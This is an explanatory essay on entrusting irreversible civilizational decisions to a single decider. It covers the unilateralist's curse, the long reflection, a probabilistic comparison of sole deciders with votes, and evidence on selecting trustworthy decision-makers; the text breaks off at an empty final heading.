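# Handing irreversible decisions for humanity to a single trusted decider

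## What it means to give one decider the final say

An irreversible civilizational decision is a choice that affects all of humanity and that nobody could undo without unacceptable losses. Publishing the recipe for an airborne plague would be one, and settling other star systems might be another. At present no single body decides such questions, and whoever has the means can act. One proposed remedy is a sole decider, meaning one person, institution or AI system that has the final say on a question many actors would otherwise settle separately. The proposal grew out of Oxford philosophy of the 2010s, partly from work on how groups of well-meaning actors go wrong and partly from a debate about how long humanity should wait before doing anything permanent.

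### Why the most optimistic actor prevails

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation considers this separately, and nineteen decide against it. The twentieth concludes that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so the planet's average temperature falls by almost a degree despite the nineteen refusals.

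Suppose the cooling in fact does more harm than good. No nation knows this, and each has only an estimate that is off by some amount, its estimate error. Some nations are too pessimistic and others too optimistic. The pessimistic ones do nothing, so their errors cause no harm. But a nation that is optimistic enough will act, and it takes only one to cause the harm. Each additional nation able to act makes this more likely. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many well-meaning actors can take a harmful step alone, the group takes it too often. In their model, a handful of actors is enough to make a moderately harmful step about as likely as not.

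The problem in this story comes from which estimate counts. Nobody is selfish or leans towards action, and the errors fall evenly on both sides of the truth. But as more people guess at a quantity, the average of their guesses tends to approach the right answer, while the highest guess drifts further above it. Economists call the same pattern in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates the goods wins them and overpays.

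In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England for sport and "a touch of home". Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits later destroyed large tracts of farmland.

Requiring everyone's consent would prevent one overly optimistic member from acting alone, but it creates the opposite problem. When any one member can block a step, the most pessimistic estimate prevails and the group does too little. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each with a veto, are often in this position. A sole decider is attractive partly because it removes both problems.

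The aerosol example simplifies the real situation. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) finds that cooling the planet by 1°C by mid-century would take at least a hundred specialised aircraft. Only ten states could manage that, and only the United States and China could do it against strong opposition. Even they would have reason to hold back, because sanctions or military strikes would hit the deploying state at once, while the benefits would be slow, uncertain and shared with everybody (Horton, 2024, *Unilateral Deployment*, SRM360). So the number of independent actors may be closer to two than twenty, which weakens the unilateralist's curse without removing it.

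Horton also describes a "free driver" problem, in which whichever country wants the coolest planet sets the temperature for all. Countries in this problem want different things, unlike the twenty nations in the curse, which share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. A real dispute over the climate would surely involve both problems.

Aerosol cooling is also not a very good example of an irreversible step. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains that natural processes remove the particles from the air, so the cooling lasts only as long as somebody keeps injecting them. The unilateralist's curse is milder when others can reverse a step, though actors still waste resources undoing one another's work or fall into a tug-of-war. It is worst when the step can't be reversed. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of scientists who accidentally make an airborne form of HIV. Most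 of them want to keep the discovery quiet, but one mentions it at a conference, and it can't be made secret again.

### Giving up the action and keeping the belief

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the journal version of the same paper, proposes that actors in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. It considers three ways of doing this.

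The actors often cannot pool their data and reasoning by talking. They may not know who the others are, or the information they would have to share may itself be dangerous to release. Even people who have heard all the same arguments still disagree.

Alternatively, each actor could privately correct its estimate by asking how good the step is likely to be, given that everyone else who could take it has judged it a bad idea. Sensible bidders at auctions do something similar when they bid below their own valuation. This method requires no communication, but each actor needs a fair guess at how many others there are and how badly they tend to err. Bostrom and colleagues concede that real people will typically be unable to do the calculations.

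Under moral deference, members of a group keep their own beliefs about a step but leave the action to the group as a whole or to one of its members. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". To show how little is required of the person chosen, the paper offers a deliberately silly rule: the tallest person able to take the step should take it if and only if they think its value is above zero, and everyone else should leave it alone.

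Letting the tallest member decide works because height is unrelated to optimism. That member's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. If any member could act alone, the highest estimate would always trigger the action. The tallest member may well be wrong, but the group no longer selects for overestimates. In the five-actor version of the model, this change alone does nearly as well as the private corrections that people find hard to make.

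The basic argument for a sole decider does not require the decider to be wise. The 2013 paper draws a parallel with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that a person normally has authority over someone else if that other person would better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following the first person's directives than by judging for himself. By that standard, a nation with no special insight might have authority over twenty others that all want what is best for humanity.

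Bostrom and colleagues note that letting the tallest member decide for the group gives no protection against that member's biases and errors, and that the rule is very unlikely to be widely accepted. The second weakness is more serious than it may seem, because the rule removes the unilateralist's curse only if everybody follows it, and the member with the most optimistic estimate is the most tempted to break it.

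"The Unilateralist's Curse" recommends that actors defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, where no vote is possible, imagine how one would go, rather than give one decider the final say. A majority vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one extreme estimate does little harm, and in the paper's model voting comes close to the best achievable result. Anyone who wants a sole decider therefore has to explain why a vote will not do. Part of the answer is that votes need time, communication and agreement on who gets one. Many international questions also have no law to defer to, and deferring to national law leaves the same problem among nations, because the most optimistic one will permit the step. But a sole decider also needs a good deal of coordination, since everybody has to know who it is and accept its answer. Its advantage over a vote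 looks fairly narrow, and would have to come from speed, secrecy or better judgment.

Much of what people now count as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have voted them down, which is an awkward objection to deference of any kind. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded more than those who failed, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little excess unilateralism did them good. This reply is plausible but hard to test. They also grant that deference helps any group that practises it, good or bad. For example, a mafia cartel that any one boss could wreck by leaving would last longer if its members deferred to the group.

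One encouraging precedent involved no single decider. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

### The long reflection, and who ends it

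The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a pause on a much larger scale, called the long reflection, in which humanity would put off irreversible choices until it had thought them through. MacAskill described it in a 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Moral uncertainty and the path to AI alignment with William MacAskill*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then keep as many options open as possible while people worked out where society ought to be heading, perhaps for a million years. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a shorter version from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, which suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years of reflection before deciding such things as whether to try to spread to the stars.

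The case for waiting rests on how often confident people have been morally wrong. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, a brilliant and morally serious thinker who defended slavery. Present-day morality probably contains equally bad errors, and a civilization that spread through the galaxy now would spread those errors too. He argues that ten thousand years of thought, compared with a future of billions of years, is like the few minutes a person might spend choosing a career.

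A ten-thousand-year pause is a unilateralist situation. Every state or company able to launch a starship will at some point ask whether humanity has thought for long enough, and the first to answer yes ends the pause for everyone. If ending it took unanimous consent, one holdout could prolong it forever. The long reflection therefore needs a decider, single or collective, at least to settle when to stop, and others have to accept its answer. MacAskill left the design of the process open in 2018, and thought it very unlikely that events would go this way.

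In *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that a free society could sustain a long pause for reflection. They calculate that even at 3% annual growth, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. A 200-year reflection meant to prepare for changes on that scale would first have to prevent them, and they ask whether that would mean banning space colonization and AI development. Their objection is strong against a pause on change in general, but weaker against a ban on a short list of steps. This is one reason so much depends on the decider's mandate, which defines the questions it may settle, the answers it may give, and how long its authority lasts.

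The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* includes the criticism that getting extinction risk close to zero will almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions, including some about global governance and space colonization. If so, a decider would be needed before the reflection begins, when people know least.

### Deciding, advising and enforcing

Goldstein and Salib also consider handing the reflection to an artificial superintelligence, which might do millions of years' worth of human thinking in an hour. Society could then be forced to obey its verdict, or the AI could defend its proposals in public, with no special power to carry them out. They call the first option illiberal and suspect the second would change little, because the AI might fail to persuade anyone.

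Those options differ in whether the trusted party decides or only advises. In the 2018 interview, MacAskill wanted AI systems to be advisers that do moral philosophy and supply arguments, while people make the judgments. He said that telling an AI to work out what is right and then do it would be "quite a reckless thing to do", even for someone sympathetic to the view that moral questions have true answers. He accepted that decisions might pass from people to AI systems gradually, over a very long time. An adviser can also become the decider in effect, without anyone choosing this, if everyone always follows its advice.

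The example of the twenty nations shows how a decider differs from an adviser, a mediator and an enforcer. An adviser would tell the nations what the aerosols would do and leave each free to act. A mediator would look for terms that all twenty could accept, and any of them could walk out. An enforcer would ground the aircraft of a nation that broke the rules, without having to judge whether the flights were wise. The decider gives a final yes or no for all twenty, including those that think it mistaken. A decider may, like the tallest member of the group, have no enforcement power, which is the ability to make a party comply with a ruling it rejects.

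A sole decider also need not be as powerful as a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses that word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI. A sole decider might instead settle one question, once, in a world that otherwise remains full of rival states. But a decider that could overrule any state on any irreversible matter, and make it obey, would come close to Bostrom's definition and would carry the risk he attaches to it: "All the eggs are in one basket." A badly run state loses people to its neighbours, or falls behind them and copies what they do better, but a singleton has no neighbours to lose people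 to or copy.

### The candidates and the standing worries

The decider acts on behalf of its principals, who here are all of humanity or the states that claim to speak for it. The decider could be a person, an institution or an AI system. A person can decide quickly and keep a secret, but has one mind's blind spots and can serve for only one lifetime. An institution, such as a court or a council, outlasts its members and can pool their estimates, but giving each member of a council a veto recreates the problem a single decider was meant to solve. An AI system could serve many principals at once, which Critch and Krueger (2020) call multi/single delegation in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The current dispute over handover is about whether to give AI systems lasting final control.

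Four worries apply to any such decider. The first is selection, because the principals must pick a decider before they have seen it face the question that matters, and one that is good at winning the post may not rule well. The second is differing aims. The tallest-decides rule assumes that everyone wants the common good, but an actual decider may want something else. The third is capture, in which an outside party or a faction gains hidden or open influence over the rulings. Capture becomes more tempting the more the rulings settle, and for this reason Critch and Krueger expect outsiders to seek a share of control over any powerful AI system. The fourth is breakdown. A decider may die, deadlock or malfunction when the question arises, and if nobody has arranged a successor, the choice goes back to whichever actor is most optimistic.

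## How one decider changes the risk of error

If a group lets its tallest member decide, the most optimistic estimate no longer automatically determines the outcome, but the decision still depends on one person's fallible estimate. Bostrom and colleagues' mathematical model of the unilateralist's curse also shows how much a sole decider reduces the risk of error, and how much better a vote does.

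### Five actors and one step

Let V be the true value of a step to humanity, positive if the step does good on balance and negative if it does harm. Nobody knows V, so each actor estimates it and favours the step if the estimate is above zero. Each estimate equals V plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and +1.

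Suppose five actors face a harmful step with V = −1. Each mistakes it for a good one only if the actor's error is above +1, which has a probability of 0.16. If any one of them may act, they avoid the step only when all five judge it correctly, which has a probability of 0.84⁵, or 0.42. The harmful step therefore goes ahead with probability 0.58. The same calculation works for other ways of deciding and for a good step with V = +1.

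| Who settles the question | Chance of taking the harmful step (V = −1) | Chance of taking the good step (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 0.58 | 0.9999 |
| A sole decider | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| A majority of the five | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| The average of the five estimates | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| All five together | 0.0001 | 0.42 |

A sole decider overestimates the value of acting as often as it underestimates it, so the bias towards action is gone. But the decision is still subject to the full random error of a single estimate. In a vote or an average, one member's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate, so both kinds of mistake become rarer.

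A single decider can't match a majority just by being more cautious. If it approved only steps that it rated above 0.87, it would take the harmful step about as rarely as a majority does, but it would reject the good step 45 times in 100, compared with 3 times in 100 for a majority.

### How good the decider would have to be

A single decider with better judgment narrows the gap. The average of five independent estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and the middle estimate, which a majority vote in effect follows, has one of about 0.54. A decider whose errors are roughly half the size of everyone else's would therefore match a majority vote among five ordinary members, but one whose errors are only a fifth smaller would still take the harmful step 11 times in 100.

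That comparison assumes independent errors, but people who read the same reports and trained at the same schools tend to make similar errors. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of rho, the variance of the average of N members (the square of its standard deviation) is rho + (1 − rho)/N, so adding members can't bring it below rho. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.6 rather than 0.2, and a group that averages its members' estimates takes the harmful step 10 times in 100 instead of about once.

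*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. It found a mean correlation of 0.77 among three AI models answering 568 forecasting questions, which makes the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. One of the models was GPT-4o, which is now old, but newer models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, as do models from the same developer. A council of AI systems may therefore protect against error little better than a single system would.

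Correlation also weakens the curse. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five free actors takes the harmful step falls from 0.58 to 0.41. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance would be 0.16 under every rule in the table.

Bias affects a sole decider more than a group, because nobody else's judgment offsets it. A decider who overrates every step by 0.5 takes the harmful one with probability 0.31, nearly double the unbiased figure. The bias would have to reach about 1.2 to raise that probability to 0.58, the figure for five actors who can each act alone. A group reduces the effect of bias only to the extent that its members' biases differ. If all five shared the same bias of +0.5 and acted on the average of their estimates, they would take the harmful step with probability 0.13, ten times as often as they would without the bias.

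The decider could also hear everyone's estimate before ruling. If it gave all five equal weight, it would do exactly as well as the average. But it would have to move 80% of the way from its own estimate to the average of the other four, and people seldom move that far. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Moving 48% is nearly right for one adviser as good as oneself, but much too little for the average of four.

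A decider who moved 37% towards the others' average would take the harmful step 6 times in 100, and one who moved 48% would do so 4 times in 100. So even a stubborn decider gains a lot from listening. Telling it how good its advisers are may not make it less stubborn. The experiments in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* gave participants feedback after every trial, and in one case told them directly how they compared with the adviser. Participants still favoured their own judgment, and on average missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained.

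A rule could require the decider to give everyone's estimate equal weight. The decider would then just be tallying those estimates, and the only reasons left for having one would be speed or secrecy.

### Asking the same question again

The table describes a single ruling. In practice, approval of an irreversible step is permanent, but a refusal lasts only until the next review, because the step's backers can propose it again a year later.

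If the decider's errors are independent from one review to the next, the chance that at least one of n reviews approves the harmful step is 1 − 0.84ⁿ. Five reviews give a chance of 0.58, the same as for five actors who can each act alone, so repeated review by one decider recreates the unilateralist's curse. The chance rises to 0.83 with ten reviews and 0.97 with twenty.

How far this happens depends on whether errors persist. *Measuring the crowd within again* set out to replicate an experiment in which Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second guess at each. In the original experiment, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, so the errors had partly changed. Averaging helped more when the guesses were three weeks apart. Expertise seems to reduce the benefit of averaging. In Fiechter and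 Kornell (2021), *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. After twelve practice trials with feedback, they became much more accurate, but they gave almost the same answer each time, and averaging their own answers no longer helped. Estimating asterisks is very different from making an irreversible decision for humanity, but a settled expert reviewing the same case seems likely to mostly repeat the earlier verdict.

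If one decider's errors have a correlation of 0.9 from review to review, the probability that the decider takes the harmful step over five reviews is 0.26. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 0.41. More persistent errors keep the risk closer to that of a single ruling, but they also make a second review nearly worthless as a check on the first.

Each new decider brings a new error of judgement, so the risk of approving a harmful step grows with the number of successors. A long reflection of ten thousand years would need 400 deciders if each served for 25 years. Suppose the harm from a proposed step is three times the size of a decider's typical error. One decider would have about a 1 in 740 chance of approving it, but if 400 successive deciders each judged it afresh, the chance that at least one approved it would be 42%.

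Keeping a record of past estimates nearly solves this. If the decider averages each new estimate with all the earlier ones and approves a step only when the average is above zero, the chance of ever approving the original harmful step, at V = −1, is about 0.20 however many reviews follow. For the much worse step, it stays near one in 740. A good step that the first review wrongly refused would also be approved eventually, because the average approaches the step's true value. But the four-hundredth decider would have to treat its own judgment as one among four hundred, which the research on advice suggests people would find very hard. Real circumstances also change, so a step that was harmful in one century might be wise in another.

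### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Economists studied the same trade-off decades before the curse was named. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) asked how an organization's structure combines these errors. They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval from one manager and then from a second above them, with a polyarchy, where each manager can launch a project alone, without knowing whether the other has already rejected it.

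A polyarchy accepts more projects, both good and bad, because a project that one decider rejects can still be accepted by another. A hierarchy accepts fewer because each project needs a second approval. The five free actors in the table are a polyarchy, and the requirement that all five agree is a very strict hierarchy. A sole decider falls between them because each project is judged only once and needs only one approval.

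The best arrangement depends on the mix of proposals. *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) describes a formula for how many votes a committee should require. A simple majority is best if half the proposals are good, a good one gains as much as a bad one loses, and members are equally prone to both kinds of error. If nine proposals in ten are bad instead, the formula gives four votes for a committee of five with the error rates in the table. It also gives four if half the proposals are good but a bad one loses nine times what a good one gains. This last case may better describe irreversible steps.

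With nine bad proposals for each good one, a sole decider who approves anything it rates above zero does net harm. If a good step counts as +1 and a bad one as −1, the decider loses 0.06 per proposal on average, while the four-out-of-five rule gains 0.08, close to the 0.10 possible with perfect knowledge. If the decider raises its approval threshold to the best possible level, it gains 0.03. So when most proposals are bad, removing the bias towards action is not enough. The decider also needs to know that most are bad and require a higher rating before approving one.

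In the 1991 paper, Sah also considers how widely a society spreads its political authority. The choice is like dividing a fortune among several investment managers of varying ability or giving it all to one. If nobody can tell good managers from bad ones in advance, the average return is the same either way, but results vary much more with a single manager. Sah's examples of concentrated power range from Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore to Idi Amin's Uganda. He adds that a bad enough period can push a society below a level from which it struggles to recover, so wide swings may do lasting harm even when the average looks acceptable.

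The analogy with splitting a fortune among ten managers is imperfect because some choices, such as whether to release a plague recipe, are all or nothing. Many people can judge such a choice, but the risk can't be divided among them, which strengthens the case for pooling their estimates. The analogy fits better when one decider rules on many questions over many years, because any lasting bias would then push all of the rulings the same way.

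### Whether people correct for the curse unaided

A sole decider would be unnecessary if actors allowed for the curse themselves. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each actor should be, assuming that true values follow a bell curve like the one for errors. With two actors, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, the threshold rises to 1. Four actors who followed this rule without communicating would take the harmful step with probability 0.09 and the good step with probability 0.94, doing better than a sole decider in both cases.

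*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* identifies a problem with the reasoning behind such caution, which treats everyone else's inaction as evidence against the step. If a scientist keeps quiet about a dangerous discovery for this reason, her colleagues can do the same. If they do, she can't infer their opinions from their silence and must again rely on her own. The game that models this choice has a stable solution in which anyone who favours publication publishes only some of the time.

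Suppose fifteen scientists can each publish a harmful paper, and each judges correctly three times in four whether to do so. If each acts on her own opinion, at least one of them publishes it 99% of the time. In the stable solution, where no scientist could do better by changing only her own strategy, this falls to about 43%. It would be 25% if one scientist decided for all, and about 2% if they decided by majority vote.

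Experiments suggest that people correct for the curse, but too little. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants. Some put scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, and others had members of the public play games for money. The paper cites the real case of a team that synthesized the horsepox virus and published its genome, which other researchers might have withheld for fear of helping someone make a weapon. Participants often forced an outcome on the group when their own information only slightly favoured it, even though others might have known more. Fear of being solely to blame for a bad result made them less willing to do this. That fear usually had the weaker influence, but it reduced the excess of forced outcomes when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

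In one of the games, a prize was hidden in one of two boxes, and the group opened box A unless any player insisted on box B. Each player received a private hint and was told the chance, from 51% to 100%, that it was right. *Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation of this game, uses the experiment's data to estimate how sure players had to be before insisting. In groups of three playing for a cent, the threshold was about 76%, almost exactly the ideal level. Raising the prize to a dollar raised the threshold by about four points. Adding more players hardly changed it. For a group of fifty, the simulation puts the threshold at 77%, while the ideal is about 97%. If that estimate holds for large groups, people's instincts work well when two or three people can act, but lead them to act too readily when dozens can.

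*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* notes some contrary evidence from Hendricks and colleagues (2003), who found that firms bidding in US federal auctions dealt with the winner's curse impressively well. Those firms are professionals that bid often and lose money on mistakes, but few people decide on an irreversible step for humanity often enough to learn from experience.

Fear of blame also matters for a sole decider, which would bear all the blame. A person who will be remembered for a catastrophe, but never for the benefits humanity missed, has good reason to err toward inaction. If this fear made the decider underrate every step by 0.5, it would take the harmful step only 7 times in 100, but the good one only 69 times in 100.

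### When a brake is worth having

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. Society often has other defences. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if most rivals would drop it, because later trials exist to catch such problems. A market economy relies on entrepreneurs pursuing ideas that most people think worthless. Long international negotiations also make countries share information before anyone acts on a global scale.

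Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare catastrophes, under-regulated areas and new technologies. Leaded petrol did its damage partly because governments in the 1920s were not equipped to regulate pollution. Experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous go through safety reviews designed for ordinary research. A sole decider is also least reliable in such cases, because people's estimates differ more widely when they have little past experience to learn from. If the errors in the model were twice as large, the probability of the harmful step would be 0.84 with five actors who are each free to act alone, 0.31 with a sole decider and 0.17 with a majority vote.

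*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that many admired figures acted alone, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general rule of deference would slow progress further.

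These cases weaken the argument for a sole decider less than they seem to. Schindler and Tubman defied people who were not pursuing the common good, so the model doesn't apply to their cases. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could have tried and then dropped. Petrov's judgment helped prevent an irreversible step. His case supports having several people who can each block such a step, and it counts against a sole decider more than against deference.

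Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, is a harder case, because most of the others with access presumably thought he should not leak them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote need not be limited to people who could act, and that many outsiders might have backed him. It therefore matters a great deal whom a sole decider answers to. One that answered to officials with security clearances would probably have refused to let Ellsberg leak the papers, while one that answered to the American public might have allowed it.

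Bostrom and colleagues add that deference to authority may have weakened in science since the Enlightenment, so the unilateralist's curse may now do more harm there than it used to. The 2013 version of the paper also suggests that luck may explain why lone action seems to have served humanity well. The successes of past mavericks could amount to one big bet on science and innovation that happened to turn out well, rather than thousands of separate wins. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if people are still too deferential, lifting the curse alone could make matters worse, because the two biases may partly offset each other.

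According to the LessWrong essay, weapons technology calls for caution, but well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor there. Two historical cases are less reassuring. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and vowed to tell no one. When war came he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later believed that he had overestimated the German threat. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates and published it to weaken what they saw as harmful nuclear secrecy. In both cases well-meaning people made a choice that could not be undone, though Bostrom and colleagues think it is too soon to say whether either choice was wrong.

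Stopping mavericks can also prevent good steps. In the model, a sole decider turns down the good step 16 times in 100, while at least one of five free actors almost always takes it. Sah notes that when photocopying became feasible, most of the big office-equipment companies saw no attractive market in it, and Xerox was an exception. If one company had decided for the whole industry, it would probably have said no. But photocopying was not an irreversible step, and a decider that rules only on irreversible steps would leave most inventors alone.

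Dissenters are also useful to a decider that consults them. A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested the motto "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally", and the model's results support the first half, thinking independently. In the model, if five advisers think alike, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, a decider that follows their average judgment takes the harmful step 10 times in 100. If the advisers argue and check for themselves, so that the correlation falls to 0.2, the decider takes it 5 times in 100.

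## Choosing a decider who can be trusted

In the model of the unilateralist's curse, the decider wants what is best for everyone and errs only by accident. Anyone appointing a real decider has to choose without being able to see the candidates' aims. A self-serving candidate will make the same promises as one who means to serve humanity, and both may have excellent references.

When people know something about themselves that the other side of a bargain can't observe, an offer tends to attract the wrong people. Economists call this adverse selection. For example, health insurance sold to everybody at one price appeals most to people who expect to fall ill. The final say over irreversible steps would appeal most to people who want power, or who want one particular step approved. Even an honest enthusiast for a step is a poor choice to rule on it, because enthusiasts are the most likely to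 have overrated it.

### Who wants the post

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about candidates with strong "dark" traits, meaning a manipulative outlook, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They suspect that such people are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because many crave power and some of the traits help them win it. Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They admit that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that fairly benign leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev also rose through autocratic systems.

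A later essay, *What is malevolence?*, puts the prevalence of psychopathy and of narcissistic personality disorder at about 2% or more each. In one survey of over 37,000 people, more than 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant suffering themselves. Agreeing with a survey statement has no consequences for the respondent, so the true share is unknown. But even a prevalence of 2% is high when one person holds the post and the rulings can't be undone.

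Anyone choosing a decider should look for signs of fanaticism as well as selfishness and cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are certain they are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. A fanatic can be brave, sincere and indifferent to money, so he might do very well on a test designed to catch selfish people. But he would be a terrible choice to preside over a long reflection, because he thinks he already has the answer.

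Grosch, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Gender differences in dishonesty when leaders make decisions*, tested whether dishonest people volunteer to lead. At a German university, 144 students each rolled a die on a computer, which recorded the true result, and then reported a result that set their own pay. Next, in teams of three, they could apply to make the report that set the whole team's pay. Among the men, 17 of the 18 who had lied for themselves applied, compared with 38 of the 51 who hadn't.

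That difference could be chance (p = 0.094). The women showed no such pattern, though only four of them had lied. Even if the effect is real, it is small, since liars made up 26% of the men and 31% of the male applicants. But the students gave up nothing by applying, and a post that takes years of campaigning to win would probably deter people who only mildly want it much more than ambitious people.

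In the same experiment, all the students had to state what they would report if they became leader, and 28% lied for the team, while only 15% had lied for themselves. So at least 18 of the 40 who lied for the team had been honest when only their own money was at stake. Most of the increase came from women, whose rate of lying rose from 5% to 24%, and a follow-up study suggests that women leaders lied when they expected most of their team to lie too. A decider for humanity would also be acting for others, so a record of honesty in their own affairs is weaker evidence that they can be trusted than it looks.

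### What a bad choice does to the people around it

It is hard to show outside a laboratory that dishonest leaders make their followers dishonest, because a corrupt firm may have picked a corrupt boss. D'Adda, Darai and Weber (2014), in *Do Leaders Affect Ethical Conduct?*, avoided this problem by choosing leaders at random. They divided 320 people into 80 groups, each with a leader and three workers. In each of ten rounds, the workers rolled a die in private and reported the number. Higher reports earned a group a bigger share of a common prize, but the prize shrank for everyone if reports were too high on average. In three-quarters of the groups, the leader could send messages to the workers, give them bonuses, or both.

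Honest reports would have averaged about 3.5. The average was 4.82 under active leaders who had reported a six in an earlier solo round, and 4.54 under other active leaders. When leaders had no powers, their earlier report made no real difference to the average (4.25 and 4.29).

Reporting a six is a crude measure of dishonesty. About 38% of participants reported one, but about 17% would have rolled a six by chance, so more than four in ten of the leaders classed as dishonest were probably telling the truth. The real effect of a dishonest leader is therefore likely to be larger than the gap of 0.28. Messages accounted for most of the extra lying and bonuses made little difference, so a decider with no budget or enforcement power might still corrupt its staff just by talking to them.

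### How much a test can tell

Suppose 90% of candidates are trustworthy, and a test passes 95% of the trustworthy ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, 855 of the 900 trustworthy ones pass, along with 20 of the 100 untrustworthy ones. Since 20 of the 875 who pass are untrustworthy, the test reduces the chance of a bad appointment from 10% to a little over 2%.

The probability that a candidate who passes is trustworthy depends heavily on who applies. If untrustworthy people are ten times as likely to put themselves forward, they make up just over half of the pool, and a candidate who passes the same test is trustworthy with probability 0.81. The probability also depends on whether candidates can fake the test. If the untrustworthy learn what the examiners want and pass as often as everyone else, it stays at its starting value of 0.90. A further test helps only if some of the untrustworthy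 people who passed the earlier one fail it. Two passes would raise the probability to 0.995 if the tests' errors were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because someone who can charm one panel is likely to charm another.

Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous candidates to be very good at seeming trustworthy. Much of what psychologists know about psychopathy comes from people in prison or treatment, who tend to be impulsive and got caught. A callous person with good self-control has no reason to see a therapist and may never break the law. Such a person can easily beat questionnaires and interviews. Fooling or bribing former colleagues is harder but possible, and brain scans might one day be harder still to beat. Althaus and Baumann want research on tests that nobody can fake, but note that a government could use such tests to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

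Competence is easier to test than honesty, because a candidate can fake good intentions but not the right answer to a hard maths problem. In *Hierarchies and decision-making in groups*, Bessey (2020) had 32 groups of three students in South Korea answer reasoning questions, such as ones on basic probability, under five rules. Under four of these rules, a leader had the final say after a ten-minute discussion.

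| How the group decided | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Leader with the best score on a financial quiz | 53% |
| Leader drawn by chance | 28% |
| Elected leader | 22% |
| Oldest member as leader | 22% |
| Majority vote | 16% |

Only the quiz winners did significantly better than a majority vote. The other differences are small enough to be chance, since each percentage is based on 32 answers. Still, there was no sign that elections among people who had just met picked the ablest member. Voting did worse here than in the model of the curse, where a majority easily beats a single decider, because the model assumes that people's errors scatter evenly around the truth. These were trick questions, which students working alone got right only 32% of the time, and when most people make the same mistake, a vote tends to confirm it. For questions like that, a decider chosen for skill has an advantage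 over a vote.

### No track record to go on

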